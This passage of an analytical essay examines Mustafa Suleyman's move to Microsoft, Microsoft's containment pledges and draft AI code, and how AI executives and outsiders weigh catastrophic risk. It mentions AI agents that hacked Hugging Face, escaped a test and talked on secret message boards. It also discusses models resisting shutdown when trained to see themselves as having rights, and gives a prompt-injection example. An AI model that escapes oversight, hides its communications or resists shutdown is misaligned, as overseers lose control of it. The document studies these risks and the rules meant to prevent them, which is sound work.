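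The FTC does not appear to have announced a result. In January 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine" deals in which large companies hire a start-up's staff without buying the start-up. Regulators had not yet undone any such deal, according to CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*. A month later, three senators urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate three newer deals of this kind, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The law firm Mintz, in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), thought it unclear whether the attention would lead to enforcement.

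The FTC also has a much broader investigation of Microsoft, which people sometimes confuse with this one. It concerns whether Microsoft uses its software licences and AI products to lock in business customers. It was still in the news in July 2026, when Kim (2026) wrote about it in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*.

Both reviews of the Inflection deal concern Microsoft's conduct. Even if the FTC decided that Microsoft should have reported the deal, that would reveal very little about why Suleyman took the job.

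### The charge that he joined what he warned against

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI to give small groups dangerous new abilities and also to make the largest companies more powerful, perhaps as powerful as some states. Critics can fairly say that Suleyman then helped make one of those companies more powerful. GZERO Media's *An inflection point for Microsoft* called the deal about as close to an acquisition as possible. Inflection, one of the few well-funded independent AI developers, lost most of its team to Microsoft, which already had a partnership with OpenAI.

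The CMA's clearance only partly answers this charge. The CMA found that Microsoft gained very few chatbot users from the deal, but the book's concern about concentration also covers expertise and computing power. The CMA found evidence that talented engineers and managers gave Inflection an advantage, and the deal also gave Microsoft access to computing clusters.

Other parts of the book support the move. Suleyman wanted critics of technology to become practitioners, and at Microsoft he could build AI for far more people than Pi had reached. He also thought governments could use the concentration of chips and cloud computing to slow AI down, so he saw concentration as useful as well as dangerous. He never promised in the book to stay out of large companies. His move is therefore in tension with the book's warning about their power but does not contradict it.

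Suleyman's move is harder to reconcile with what his book says about public purpose. The book recommends companies that combine profit with a social mission, and he left one for an ordinary corporation. The duty to balance profit against public benefit binds such a company's directors and doesn't follow employees to their next jobs. If the CMA is right that the team was the core of Inflection's business, most of what the duty had governed moved to Microsoft without the duty. Suleyman had seen a similar weakness at DeepMind, where the health unit's outside reviewers asked what would happen to its promises if Google took control.

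### The defence that he needed scale

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need enormous computing power. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the 22,000 chips in Inflection's planned cluster would have cost about $660 million, half of its June 2023 funding round. Companies also need newer chips for each generation of models. Microsoft's revenue in 2023 was about $212 billion, so it took in as much money every three days as Inflection had ever raised.

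Pi brought in no subscription money. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's models because Pi had too few users.

The CMA's decision also includes an explanation from somebody on Inflection's side of the deal, who told the regulator that the move let the team realise their "personal ambitions" and keep working on consumer AI with the money they needed. The CMA blacked out the name, but a submission with the same date describes handpicking Inflection's team, so the explanation probably came from Suleyman or another founder. Whoever gave it had an interest in making the deal sound reasonable, because the CMA was deciding whether to object to it.

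NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, gives a reason to doubt that Inflection was desperate, noting that people had seen it as a formidable early entrant in the AI race rather than a struggling start-up that needed a buyer. But that was the view from outside, nine months after a very large funding round. The CMA had better evidence of how the business was doing. Its internal documents and traffic figures suggest that Inflection had money but no growth, and would have found it hard to raise the next billion.

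The claim that a large company gives an insider more influence is weaker than the claim about money. Suleyman had already worked inside Google and failed to win DeepMind its independent trustees, so he knew well that an owner can overrule the people who build its technology. His position at Microsoft was more senior, which may have made him more hopeful, but Microsoft could change it at any time and did so in 2026.

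### What the move shows about his motives

Suleyman could have moved to Microsoft because he was ambitious, because he wanted to make AI safer or because he needed money. Suppose a reader starts by thinking that each is equally likely to have been his main motive. She estimates that he would have moved with probability 0.6 if it was ambition, 0.5 if it was safety and 0.7 if it was money. After learning that he moved, she should put the three at about 33%, 28% and 39%. She has learned almost nothing about his motive, because the move was fairly likely in every case. The motives can also be mixed, as they are in the explanation given to the CMA.

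In similar deals, Amazon hired the founders of the start-up Adept, and Nvidia hired the chief executive of the chip company Groq. None of them had written *The Coming Wave*, so a belief in containment is not necessary to explain such a move, though it may still have been Suleyman's reason.

The timing does not support the idea that Suleyman wrote the book to get the Microsoft job. Microsoft had invested in Inflection before the book appeared, so he did not need the book to get its attention. The letter of intent came six months after publication, though the CMA redacted the date negotiations began.

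Inflection had another option, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. According to one account given to the CMA, the company had considered selling AI to businesses, but Suleyman wanted something else, and Inflection then decided that the Microsoft deal was right. The CMA redacted the description of what he wanted. The remaining staff went on to sell AI to businesses, so the company could continue without Suleyman, although probably not as a developer of frontier models for the public.

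Suleyman's requests to Microsoft would be much better evidence of his motives than the move itself. At DeepMind he had wanted trustees with real power over the company. Conviction would be the most likely motive if he asked Microsoft for something similar, such as the right to delay an unsafe model, and accepted lower pay to get it, while ambition would be more likely if he bargained only over his title and shares. The agreements the CMA describes cover staff, technology, legal claims, credit and technical support, with no mention of safety or outside oversight. However, the CMA removed many of the terms and did not publish his employment contract, where such a condition would most likely be.

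## Suleyman's containment principle at Microsoft

Since joining Microsoft, Suleyman has said publicly that an AI company should be able to contain the technology before it builds more powerful systems. *The Coming Wave* uses "containment" to mean the ability to limit, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. Suleyman now leads Microsoft's model development, so readers can compare this principle with what his own laboratory does.

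### What containment requires

In the book, containment is mostly society's job, done through licences, audits and treaties. On 7 January 2026, Suleyman applied the word to individual AI systems. He wrote on X that containment means setting boundaries on a system, restricting its agency and enforcing the limits, while alignment means getting it to act in humanity's interests. He thought the industry was discussing alignment too early, because "You can't steer something you can't control." He called alignment without enforceable limits little more than "asking nicely", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*.

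The newer meaning is narrower. Microsoft could control its own models perfectly while other developers' models reached the small groups that the book warns about. But it is also easier to check. A company that puts containment first would have to do at least four things:

- stop a system whenever it chooses, and show in tests that the system does not resist
- limit the system's access, tools and running time, and show that it stays within those limits
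- let outsiders verify both claims, as Suleyman's book recommends
- delay or abandon a system that fails

Suleyman's order of priorities makes sense for today's systems, because a company can correct a badly aligned model if it can still switch the model off. It is less clear that it works for a system much more capable than its makers. Such a system might find a way around any limit they set, so controlling it would depend on its alignment, and a company could not solve control first and alignment later.

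### From a contractual limit to a voluntary one

Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman told the magazine that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. A revised agreement then freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

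Suleyman says AI needs limits that someone outside the company can enforce. The old cap on Microsoft's models was such a limit, and he welcomed its end. He could reply, with good reason, that the cap protected OpenAI's business, not the public, and that OpenAI was free to train larger models while it was in force. Microsoft still replaced a contractual limit with limits that it sets itself.

On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took this as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race to build AGI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay published on Microsoft AI's site with the announcement, Suleyman promised systems that would stay "within limits" and "tend towards the domain specific", without high degrees of autonomy. His example is medicine, where NDTV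 Profit reports that a Microsoft system reached 85% accuracy on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for doctors.

"Superintelligence" is a poor name for this plan. In the same essay, Suleyman describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks, which a diagnostic system does not do. On a podcast, he called a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently "the anti-goal". The essay therefore rules out the most frightening kind of system but leaves Microsoft much freedom to build general ones.

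The person who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, expected some people to accuse Suleyman of "safety washing", or using safety language to improve a company's image. The poster thought Suleyman was making an honest attempt to deal with the future.

### The pledge to stop

In an interview with Bloomberg that December, Suleyman promised Microsoft would stop developing any system that had the potential to "run away from us". He described containment and alignment as red lines and admitted this position was still "novel" in the industry.

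Keeping the pledge might require Microsoft to abandon a model after spending billions of dollars on it. It is also hard to hold Suleyman to the pledge, because almost any capable system has some potential to escape control, and someone has to decide how much is too much. One manager might stop at a risk of one in a thousand and another at one in ten, and both could say they had kept the promise.

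In September 2026, Suleyman dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, calling it "not really a helpful frame" (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He may be right that nobody can calculate such a number, but his own pledge still needs an estimate of risk or a substitute, such as a rule that Microsoft stops work on any model that resists shutdown during testing.

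When Microsoft narrowed Suleyman's job in March 2026, he stopped running its Copilot assistant but kept the work the pledge covers. He therefore has less say over the products through which customers use the models, and should not take all the blame or credit for how Microsoft deploys them.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft states the principle in most detail in the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that Microsoft AI released on 14 September 2026. The draft covers the MAI models, which Suleyman's division trains. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

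In Microsoft's chain of command, the code comes first, then the policies of the operator (a business that builds a product on the model), then the wishes of the user. If a bank used an MAI model to answer customers' questions, the bank could forbid the model to recommend investments, and a customer could not overrule the bank. Neither the bank nor the customer could order the model to ignore a shutdown command.

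Two groups of rules stand above anything an operator or user wants. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists what they cover:

| Absolute Constraints: models must not help with | Human Control Requirements: models must |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons | Accept interruption, correction and shutdown |
| Offensive cyberattacks | Stay within the scope people have authorised |
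| Harmful manipulation on a large scale | Not set goals of their own or increase their own access |
| Child sexual abuse material and malicious deepfakes | Not hide records of their actions from human auditors |
| Unlawful or mass surveillance of civilians | Stop autonomous work when its authorisation expires |
| Violence, terrorism or persecution | Use only the access a task requires |

Some of the rules address ways AI agents could slip out of control. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that text a model finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority by default. If a web page contains the words "send your user's password here", the model should treat them as information about the page, not as an order. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft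 also says it will not allow its models to reason or communicate with other agents in ways people cannot easily understand. The secret message boards behind the Hugging Face attack show why such a rule matters.

Microsoft also accepts a commercial cost, because a model should fail at a task if it can finish only by seriously violating the code. A customer who pays an agent to move files overnight might find that it stopped halfway because its authorisation ran out. An executive who cared only about sales would be reluctant to promise this, though many businesses may prefer an obedient agent to a more capable one they cannot trust.

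### What binds Microsoft and who enforces it

The code does not yet govern any model, and Microsoft says it has not trained its current models on the draft. The company opened a six-week public consultation and planned to publish a revised version at the end of the year to guide the development of models from 2027. It is therefore too early for critics to fault a 2026 model for breaking the code, or for Suleyman's defenders to cite the code as evidence that the present models are safe.

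Even the final version will have narrow limits. Hennis reports three:

- The code covers MAI models but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts.
- It is a "north star", in Microsoft's words, and does not guarantee how models perform today.
- It changes nobody's duties under the law or under a contract.

Excluding hosted models weakens the code considerably. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud business, and the code does not apply to them however dangerous they become. Suleyman does not control how OpenAI trains its models, but Microsoft decides which ones to host and could refuse those that failed the same tests.

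The code also does not limit how large a model may be. The published rules concern behaviour, and Help Net Security's summary of them includes no cap on the computing power used in training. Under a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft looks for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models, rates the risk to national security or public safety as low, medium, high or critical, and sets safeguards according to the rating. This is closer to containment than a limit on size would be, because a model's size does not determine whether it is dangerous, but it relies on Microsoft to rate its own models.

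Microsoft also enforces the code. It writes the rules, trains the models, runs the tests and decides what to do about a failure, and no outside body can stop a release. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, could change this from 2028 if Microsoft trains a model large enough to be covered, because the company would then have a legal duty in that state to keep the promises in its published safety framework.

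Under the code's chain of command, "human control" means control first by Microsoft, then by its business customers, and last by the person using the model. There are good reasons for this order, since a user might be a criminal. But *The Coming Wave* warns about companies that become as powerful as states, and a code that keeps machines subordinate to one such company does nothing about that danger.

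### Tests and outside checks

Microsoft has begun to turn the code into tests. It chose 15 basic behaviours, from openness to support for people's autonomy, and divided each into smaller features that evaluators can score. In one test, a user seeks an emotional bond and the model has to be clear that it is artificial. In another, a user tells it to stop a file transfer, and it has to stop without undoing the steps already completed.

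InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations, which Microsoft generated with its own model MAI-Thinking-1. Conversations are a reasonable way to check for flattery or false reassurance, but a poor way to check containment, because a model may describe the right action and then do something else when it has passwords, tools and several hours to work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test in which they could take actions.

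Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent broke its limits once in every 1,000 runs, 100 tests would miss the fault about 90% of the time. Customers running the agent a million times would see about 1,000 failures. To rule out failures this rare, Microsoft would need several thousand clean runs of a realistic test, preferably including some by people who wanted the agent to fail.

In July 2023, before Suleyman arrived, Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to having independent experts test, before release, any new and highly capable foundation model it trained itself, and to sharing summaries with "key stakeholders". It has since set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The alliance is evidence that Microsoft works with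 outsiders, but it does not establish that they tested each MAI model before release, which is what the company promised.

Suleyman had a chance to go further in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Suleyman told Herrera that coordination between laboratories "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He then listed obstacles to embedded evaluators. The industry would have to find a neutral party, decide what the evaluators would do and when they would start, and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Sam Altman had said was coming.

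These obstacles are real, but they did not stop Anthropic from making the commitment alone. Outside audits are also among the proposals in *The Coming Wave* that went most clearly against Suleyman's interests, so they are one of the best tests of whether he meant what he wrote. He still supports the idea in general, but by mid-September he had not committed Microsoft to the strongest version available.

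### Military customers and the protests of 2025

The code's limits are relevant to a complaint that Microsoft employees made more than a year before the code appeared. On 4 April 2025, an employee interrupted Suleyman's speech at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event in Redmond. She called him a war profiteer and accused Microsoft of supplying AI to the Israeli military for its war in Gaza. Suleyman thanked her for her protest and said he heard her. Microsoft dismissed her soon afterwards.

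In May, Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. More protests followed at the Redmond campus, and the company dismissed more employees. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a new review had found evidence for parts of the report and that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

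The accusation against Suleyman personally was weak, because he ran consumer AI and not the cloud business that served the military. The episode is better evidence about containment in the book's sense. Microsoft could switch off services that ran in its own data centres, and eventually did. But it first reported that it had found no evidence of harm, then acted on information from journalists, and it could not monitor software on a customer's own machines.

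The code might not have prevented any of this. It forbids MAI models to help with mass surveillance of civilians, but it does not cover cloud storage or other companies' models. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft also acknowledges that authorised organisations in national security, public safety and some other fields may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not provide. An exception for defensive cybersecurity is easy to justify, but one for national security could weaken the ban on surveillance, depending on who grants it and whether anyone outside Microsoft learns of it.

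### New models and AI that improves AI

Microsoft was also trying to catch up while it wrote these rules. At its Build conference in 2026, Suleyman announced seven new models and said the company needed AI "that places humanity first", according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. He also wanted to keep developers "building at the absolute frontier".

Most of the seven models fit the promise of specialised systems, since they generate images, produce speech or transcribe it. MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, is harder to call domain-specific, because a company can apply a reasoning model to almost any problem. The coding model has a narrow skill, writing software, but AI systems need that skill to help build their successors.

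Suleyman was already asking for limits on self-improving AI in 2023. In *Really, really nervous*, Abhijith M B (2026) reports that Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability in November 2026, and adds that Microsoft had not slowed down and was bringing AI agents to Windows 11.

Putting an assistant on a personal computer is very different from letting a model redesign itself, so the two facts together do not show that Suleyman did anything wrong. His December 2025 pledge covered only systems that could escape human control, and nobody has shown that an MAI model could. But the human-control rules leave a gap. They forbid a model to set its own goals or extend its own access, yet they would allow Microsoft's engineers to tell a model to write most of the code for the next one and approve the result after a brief look.

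Microsoft also gave up less by promising restraint than a leading developer would have. The company says it will accept less generality, autonomy or capability in return for control. A laboratory that trails its competitors does not yet have to sacrifice much to do this, and it may gain customers by presenting caution as an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work on their most capable systems in 2026. A comparable decision by Suleyman, such as withholding a finished model that outperformed its competitors, would show that Microsoft is willing to sacrifice an advantage, which an essay or a draft code cannot show.

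### The dispute over model welfare

Two days after the code appeared, Suleyman published an essay criticizing how Anthropic treats Claude, its AI model. Anthropic wrote a constitution that it uses to shape how Claude thinks and behaves. According to Constantin (2026), in *We must not sleepwalk*, Suleyman objects that the constitution trains Claude to expect that "it may be conscious and deserving of independent agency".

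Suleyman argues that Anthropic teaches Claude ideas about moral status and uncertain consciousness, which Claude then repeats in a persuasive first-person voice. In his view, people, perhaps including Anthropic's own staff, take these answers as signs of an inner life, though they only reflect what the company put in. He calls this "an epistemic hall of mirrors". He concludes that an AI that believes its welfare and rights are under attack could become impossible to control.

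Suleyman has commercial reasons to make the argument. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and buys its models, and in June 2026 he said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for them. Customers who thought Claude was hard to control might choose an MAI model instead. But Microsoft is also an investor in Anthropic, so damage to Anthropic's reputation could cost it money. The size of each of these opposing interests is not public.

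The timing gives Suleyman some support. In August 2025, he was already arguing that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a digital person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wanted systems that never claimed to suffer or to wish for a life of their own. That was ten months before his remark about eliminating Anthropic's bill and more than a year before the code, so he did not invent the view for this dispute, although he worked for a competitor throughout.

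Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude is conscious. Its *Exploring model welfare* describes a research programme the company began to investigate the question, and cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that conscious AI systems might be possible in the near term and might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic presents the programme as part of responsible development and connects it with its safety work. Its constitution gives first priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut Claude down or retrain it.

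This priority answers part of Suleyman's criticism. He dislikes Anthropic's statement that it wants Claude to feel free to refuse to help, as a "conscientious objector". But refusing a task is different from resisting shutdown, and MAI models may refuse tasks too. The real disagreement is over the reason for refusing, since Microsoft wants a model to refuse because a rule forbids the task, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to hold values of its own that might lead it to refuse. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the constitution much as Suleyman does, as describing a free agent that acts on values it endorses.

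People who don't sell a rival model have also made the safety argument. *Sympathy for the Model, or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*, a post on LessWrong, argues that telling Claude its moral weight is an open question amounts to telling it that it may be selfish and unaligned, and that the model might then learn to behave that way. The post accepts Anthropic studying AI welfare but objects to including the speculation in the document used to train Claude.

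Suleyman's argument does not require AIs to lack consciousness, because training a model to believe it has rights could be dangerous whether or not it has any. Yet he states as a fact that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer", though philosophers have no agreed test for consciousness. If he is wrong, his approach has its own danger, because a model trained never to report suffering could not warn anyone about it. One reader of his superintelligence essay on LessWrong worried that he would conclude there are "no valid ethical concerns" about digital minds.

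His position may have changed since. In November 2026, Landymore reported that Suleyman was open to agents deserving rights. This is hard to reconcile with an essay Suleyman had published two months earlier, unless he meant something much narrower than moral rights.

An experiment could test the safety part of the dispute. Researchers could train two copies of a model that differed only in whether the training documents discussed its possible welfare, give both copies real tools, and count how often each tried to avoid shutdown. If outsiders ran the test, neither company's financial interests would affect the result. Until someone does this, Suleyman's warning and Anthropic's assurance that Claude will put oversight first are both plausible but untested claims from commercial competitors.

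### Commitments and evidence

The table covers commitments by Suleyman or Microsoft, along with two positions he took that his company has not clearly adopted.

| Commitment or position | Evidence of compliance | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts test highly capable models before release (2023) | An alliance with 18 universities | Whether outsiders tested each MAI model, and what they found |
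| No system updates its own code without human oversight (Suleyman's proposal, 2023) | None public | How much Microsoft uses AI to build AI, and how closely people check the work |
| Specialised systems with limited autonomy (November 2025) | Medical, speech and image systems | How general Microsoft will make its reasoning models |
| No further work on a system that could "run away from us" (December 2025) | No MAI model is known to have escaped control | What level of risk would stop the work, who decides, and whether Microsoft has ever stopped a project |
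| Containment before alignment (January 2026) | Human-control rules in the draft code | Whether the current models would pass tests of those rules |
| Models accept interruption and shutdown (September 2026) | A first set of tests, based on conversations | The results, and how models behave with real tools |
| No help with mass surveillance of civilians (September 2026) | Microsoft disabled some Israeli military services in 2025, before the code | Which national-security customers will get exceptions |
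| A revised code guides models from 2027 | A public consultation on the draft | What Microsoft will change, and whether anyone outside will check that it uses the code |
| Laboratories disclose capabilities to third parties (Suleyman's call, September 2026) | None beyond Microsoft's existing work with outsiders | Whether Microsoft will admit embedded evaluators or join a pact |

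## What people with other interests say about the same dangers

Suleyman's record at Microsoft is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest, as is much of what Schmidt has said since *Genesis*. Comparing the two men with other people is another way to test the charge. If commercial interest explains their warnings, we would expect most people with a similar stake to give similar warnings, and most people without one not to.

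| | Warn of catastrophe | Reassure, urge speed or doubt the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial stake in AI | Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt | Reid Hoffman, Marc Andreessen, Alex Karp |
| No comparable stake | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, Cal Newport |

None of the four groups is empty. Some people warn without a large stake, and some people with a large stake do not warn.

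### Executives who reassure

Hoffman is the closest comparison with Suleyman. They founded Inflection together, and Hoffman has been a director of Microsoft and Suleyman an executive there. Yet *Superagency* (2025), by Hoffman and Greg Beato, is a hopeful book. They argue that AI will give people more control over their lives, and that developers should release it early, learn from its users and correct its faults as they go.

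Suleyman and Hoffman both had a stake in Inflection, so that shared stake cannot explain why Suleyman wrote a warning and Hoffman a reassurance. Suleyman may still have written out of self-interest, since two founders can promote the same industry in different ways. But a critic who says that his stake produced his warning has to explain why a similar stake led Hoffman to reassure readers instead.

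Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on consumer apps and say that engineers have a duty to help defend their country. They expect America's adversaries to build military AI without pausing to debate it. Karp acknowledges that AI is risky, and in a 2023 essay for *The New York Times* he accepted that even the people who build language models do not fully understand how they work. But he treats falling behind as the greater danger, a view that suits Palantir's business with the Pentagon.

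Schmidt, who has a drone company, also wants the military to adopt AI quickly, so both men's views on this subject match their investments, as the self-interest charge predicts. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down would cause deaths, a view that suits his investments too.

### Outsiders who warn

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and has since estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He was 75 and already famous, and he had sold a start-up to Google ten years earlier, so he probably gave up little by leaving. But he said that Google had behaved responsibly, so he does not seem to have been acting on a grudge.

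Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should ban its development by treaty.

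Hinton and Bengio want a ban too, though not necessarily a permanent one. Turning Point USA lists both among the signatories of an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to the text reprinted by the Center for AI Safety, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

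### Comparing their claims

The table separates two dangers from what each person wants done about the pace of development.

| Person | Losing control of AI | Misuse by small groups | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | Serious; would stop a system that could escape | His main warning | Slow down, but build "humanist" superintelligence |
| Schmidt | AI may usurp human judgement | Keep dangerous AI from rogue actors | Opposed a pause in 2023; would deter a race to dominate through AI |
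| Hoffman | Manageable by correcting faults | Manageable as AI spreads | Keep releasing systems |
| Karp | Some guardrails may be necessary | Worries more about hostile states | Build military AI faster |
| Hinton | 10–20% chance of extinction | Fears cyberattacks and engineered viruses | Prohibit superintelligence for now |
| Bengio | Fears AI agents with goals of their own | Fears AI-assisted weapons | Prohibit superintelligence for now |
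| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain extinction | Secondary, since superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it | Ban superintelligence by treaty |
| Critics of AI hype | Doubt that it is near | Stress present harms | Resist the companies' claims |

Suleyman and Schmidt agree with Hinton and Bengio about both dangers, so a person could believe in them without having a commercial interest. The self-interest charge is more plausible when applied to the executives' views on how fast AI should advance. None of the executives in the table asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, but all the outsiders who warn of catastrophe do.

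Different estimates of the risk can explain at most part of this. Soares writes that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and someone whose estimate is near the bottom of that range may accept risks that Soares would not. But Hinton's estimate is close to that of Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade and still works at Anthropic. Hubinger's job may have influenced his view of what to do, but it is just as possible that people who want a ban rarely stay at companies trying to build what they want banned.

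Schmidt's support for deterrence through sabotage looks less self-interested when compared with the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who own no defence company. They would also let governments, as a last resort, destroy a data centre that broke their proposed treaty.

### The July 2026 letter

Employees of AI companies, most of whom have a stake in their employers' success, published a joint warning, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* states that AI progress may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the most advanced AI development.

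The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Most worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. An estimate reprinted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the proportion of staff who had signed by the first evening:

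| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, and the true share at Google is probably lower, because some signatories worked in other parts of the company. The 96% who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have heard of the letter yet.

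Most signatories risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees were agreeing with their employers. Sam Altman said that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

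CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) notes that slowing down runs counter to the companies' business goals. That is true of a company that slows down alone and loses customers to its rivals, but a slowdown that bound every company would hurt each of them much less. The letter's signatories ask for tools to make a slowdown of all companies possible, so the letter is weak evidence that they were speaking against their interests.

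The individual comments are more informative. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list and 70 public comments on the first day. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Neither comment would help a company sell AI, and both commenters gave their names.

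Other signatories disagreed. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the present pace was dangerous yet, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture. Another 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared for their jobs, which would suggest that signing openly was risky, but they avoided that risk by staying anonymous.

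Soares thought the letter was still "softpedaling". He objected to its opening, which says only that a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not begin by praising the commutes it could provide. Thezvi, who supports the letter, replied that its mild wording let more people sign. The letter therefore shows what many employees could accept, and some of them privately believe the situation is much worse.

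### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up more than the other signatories did. He was 27 and had spent about three years training models at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in May 2026. He signed the July letter and resigned on 8 September. In a post viewed more than 100 million times, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

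Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He could have waited until November and given the same warning as a shareholder. Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 55% above its last private round. Nobody has published how many shares he was due to receive.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought this protected him from the accusation that he would profit from the company's public offering. It does, but he kept his OpenAI shares and could still make a lot of money if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned. At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked why he did not give those up too. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and he agreed that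 it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that a few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

His openness about the money makes him look more honest but less selfless. The OpenAI shares do not explain his warning, because he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government that believed him might restrict both. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence of sincerity because it means losing money, whereas most people who signed the letter gave up little by signing.

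Coxon's resignation is much weaker evidence that he is right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would. Critics quoted by Forlini complained that he revealed no documents or specific misconduct, but he did not claim to be exposing a secret. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under.

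Coxon also made two claims about executives' motives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express more of them in private. If so, these executives understate their fears in public, which is the opposite of the hype charge. At Stanford, he said that AI companies' talk of slowing down is "lip service" meant to keep employees from leaving. That would be a self-interested reason to warn, but one unrelated to customers or investors. Both claims could be true, because an executive can be frightened and still run a company that moves as fast as it can. Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations, but he has offered only his word for either claim.

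### The outsiders' own interests

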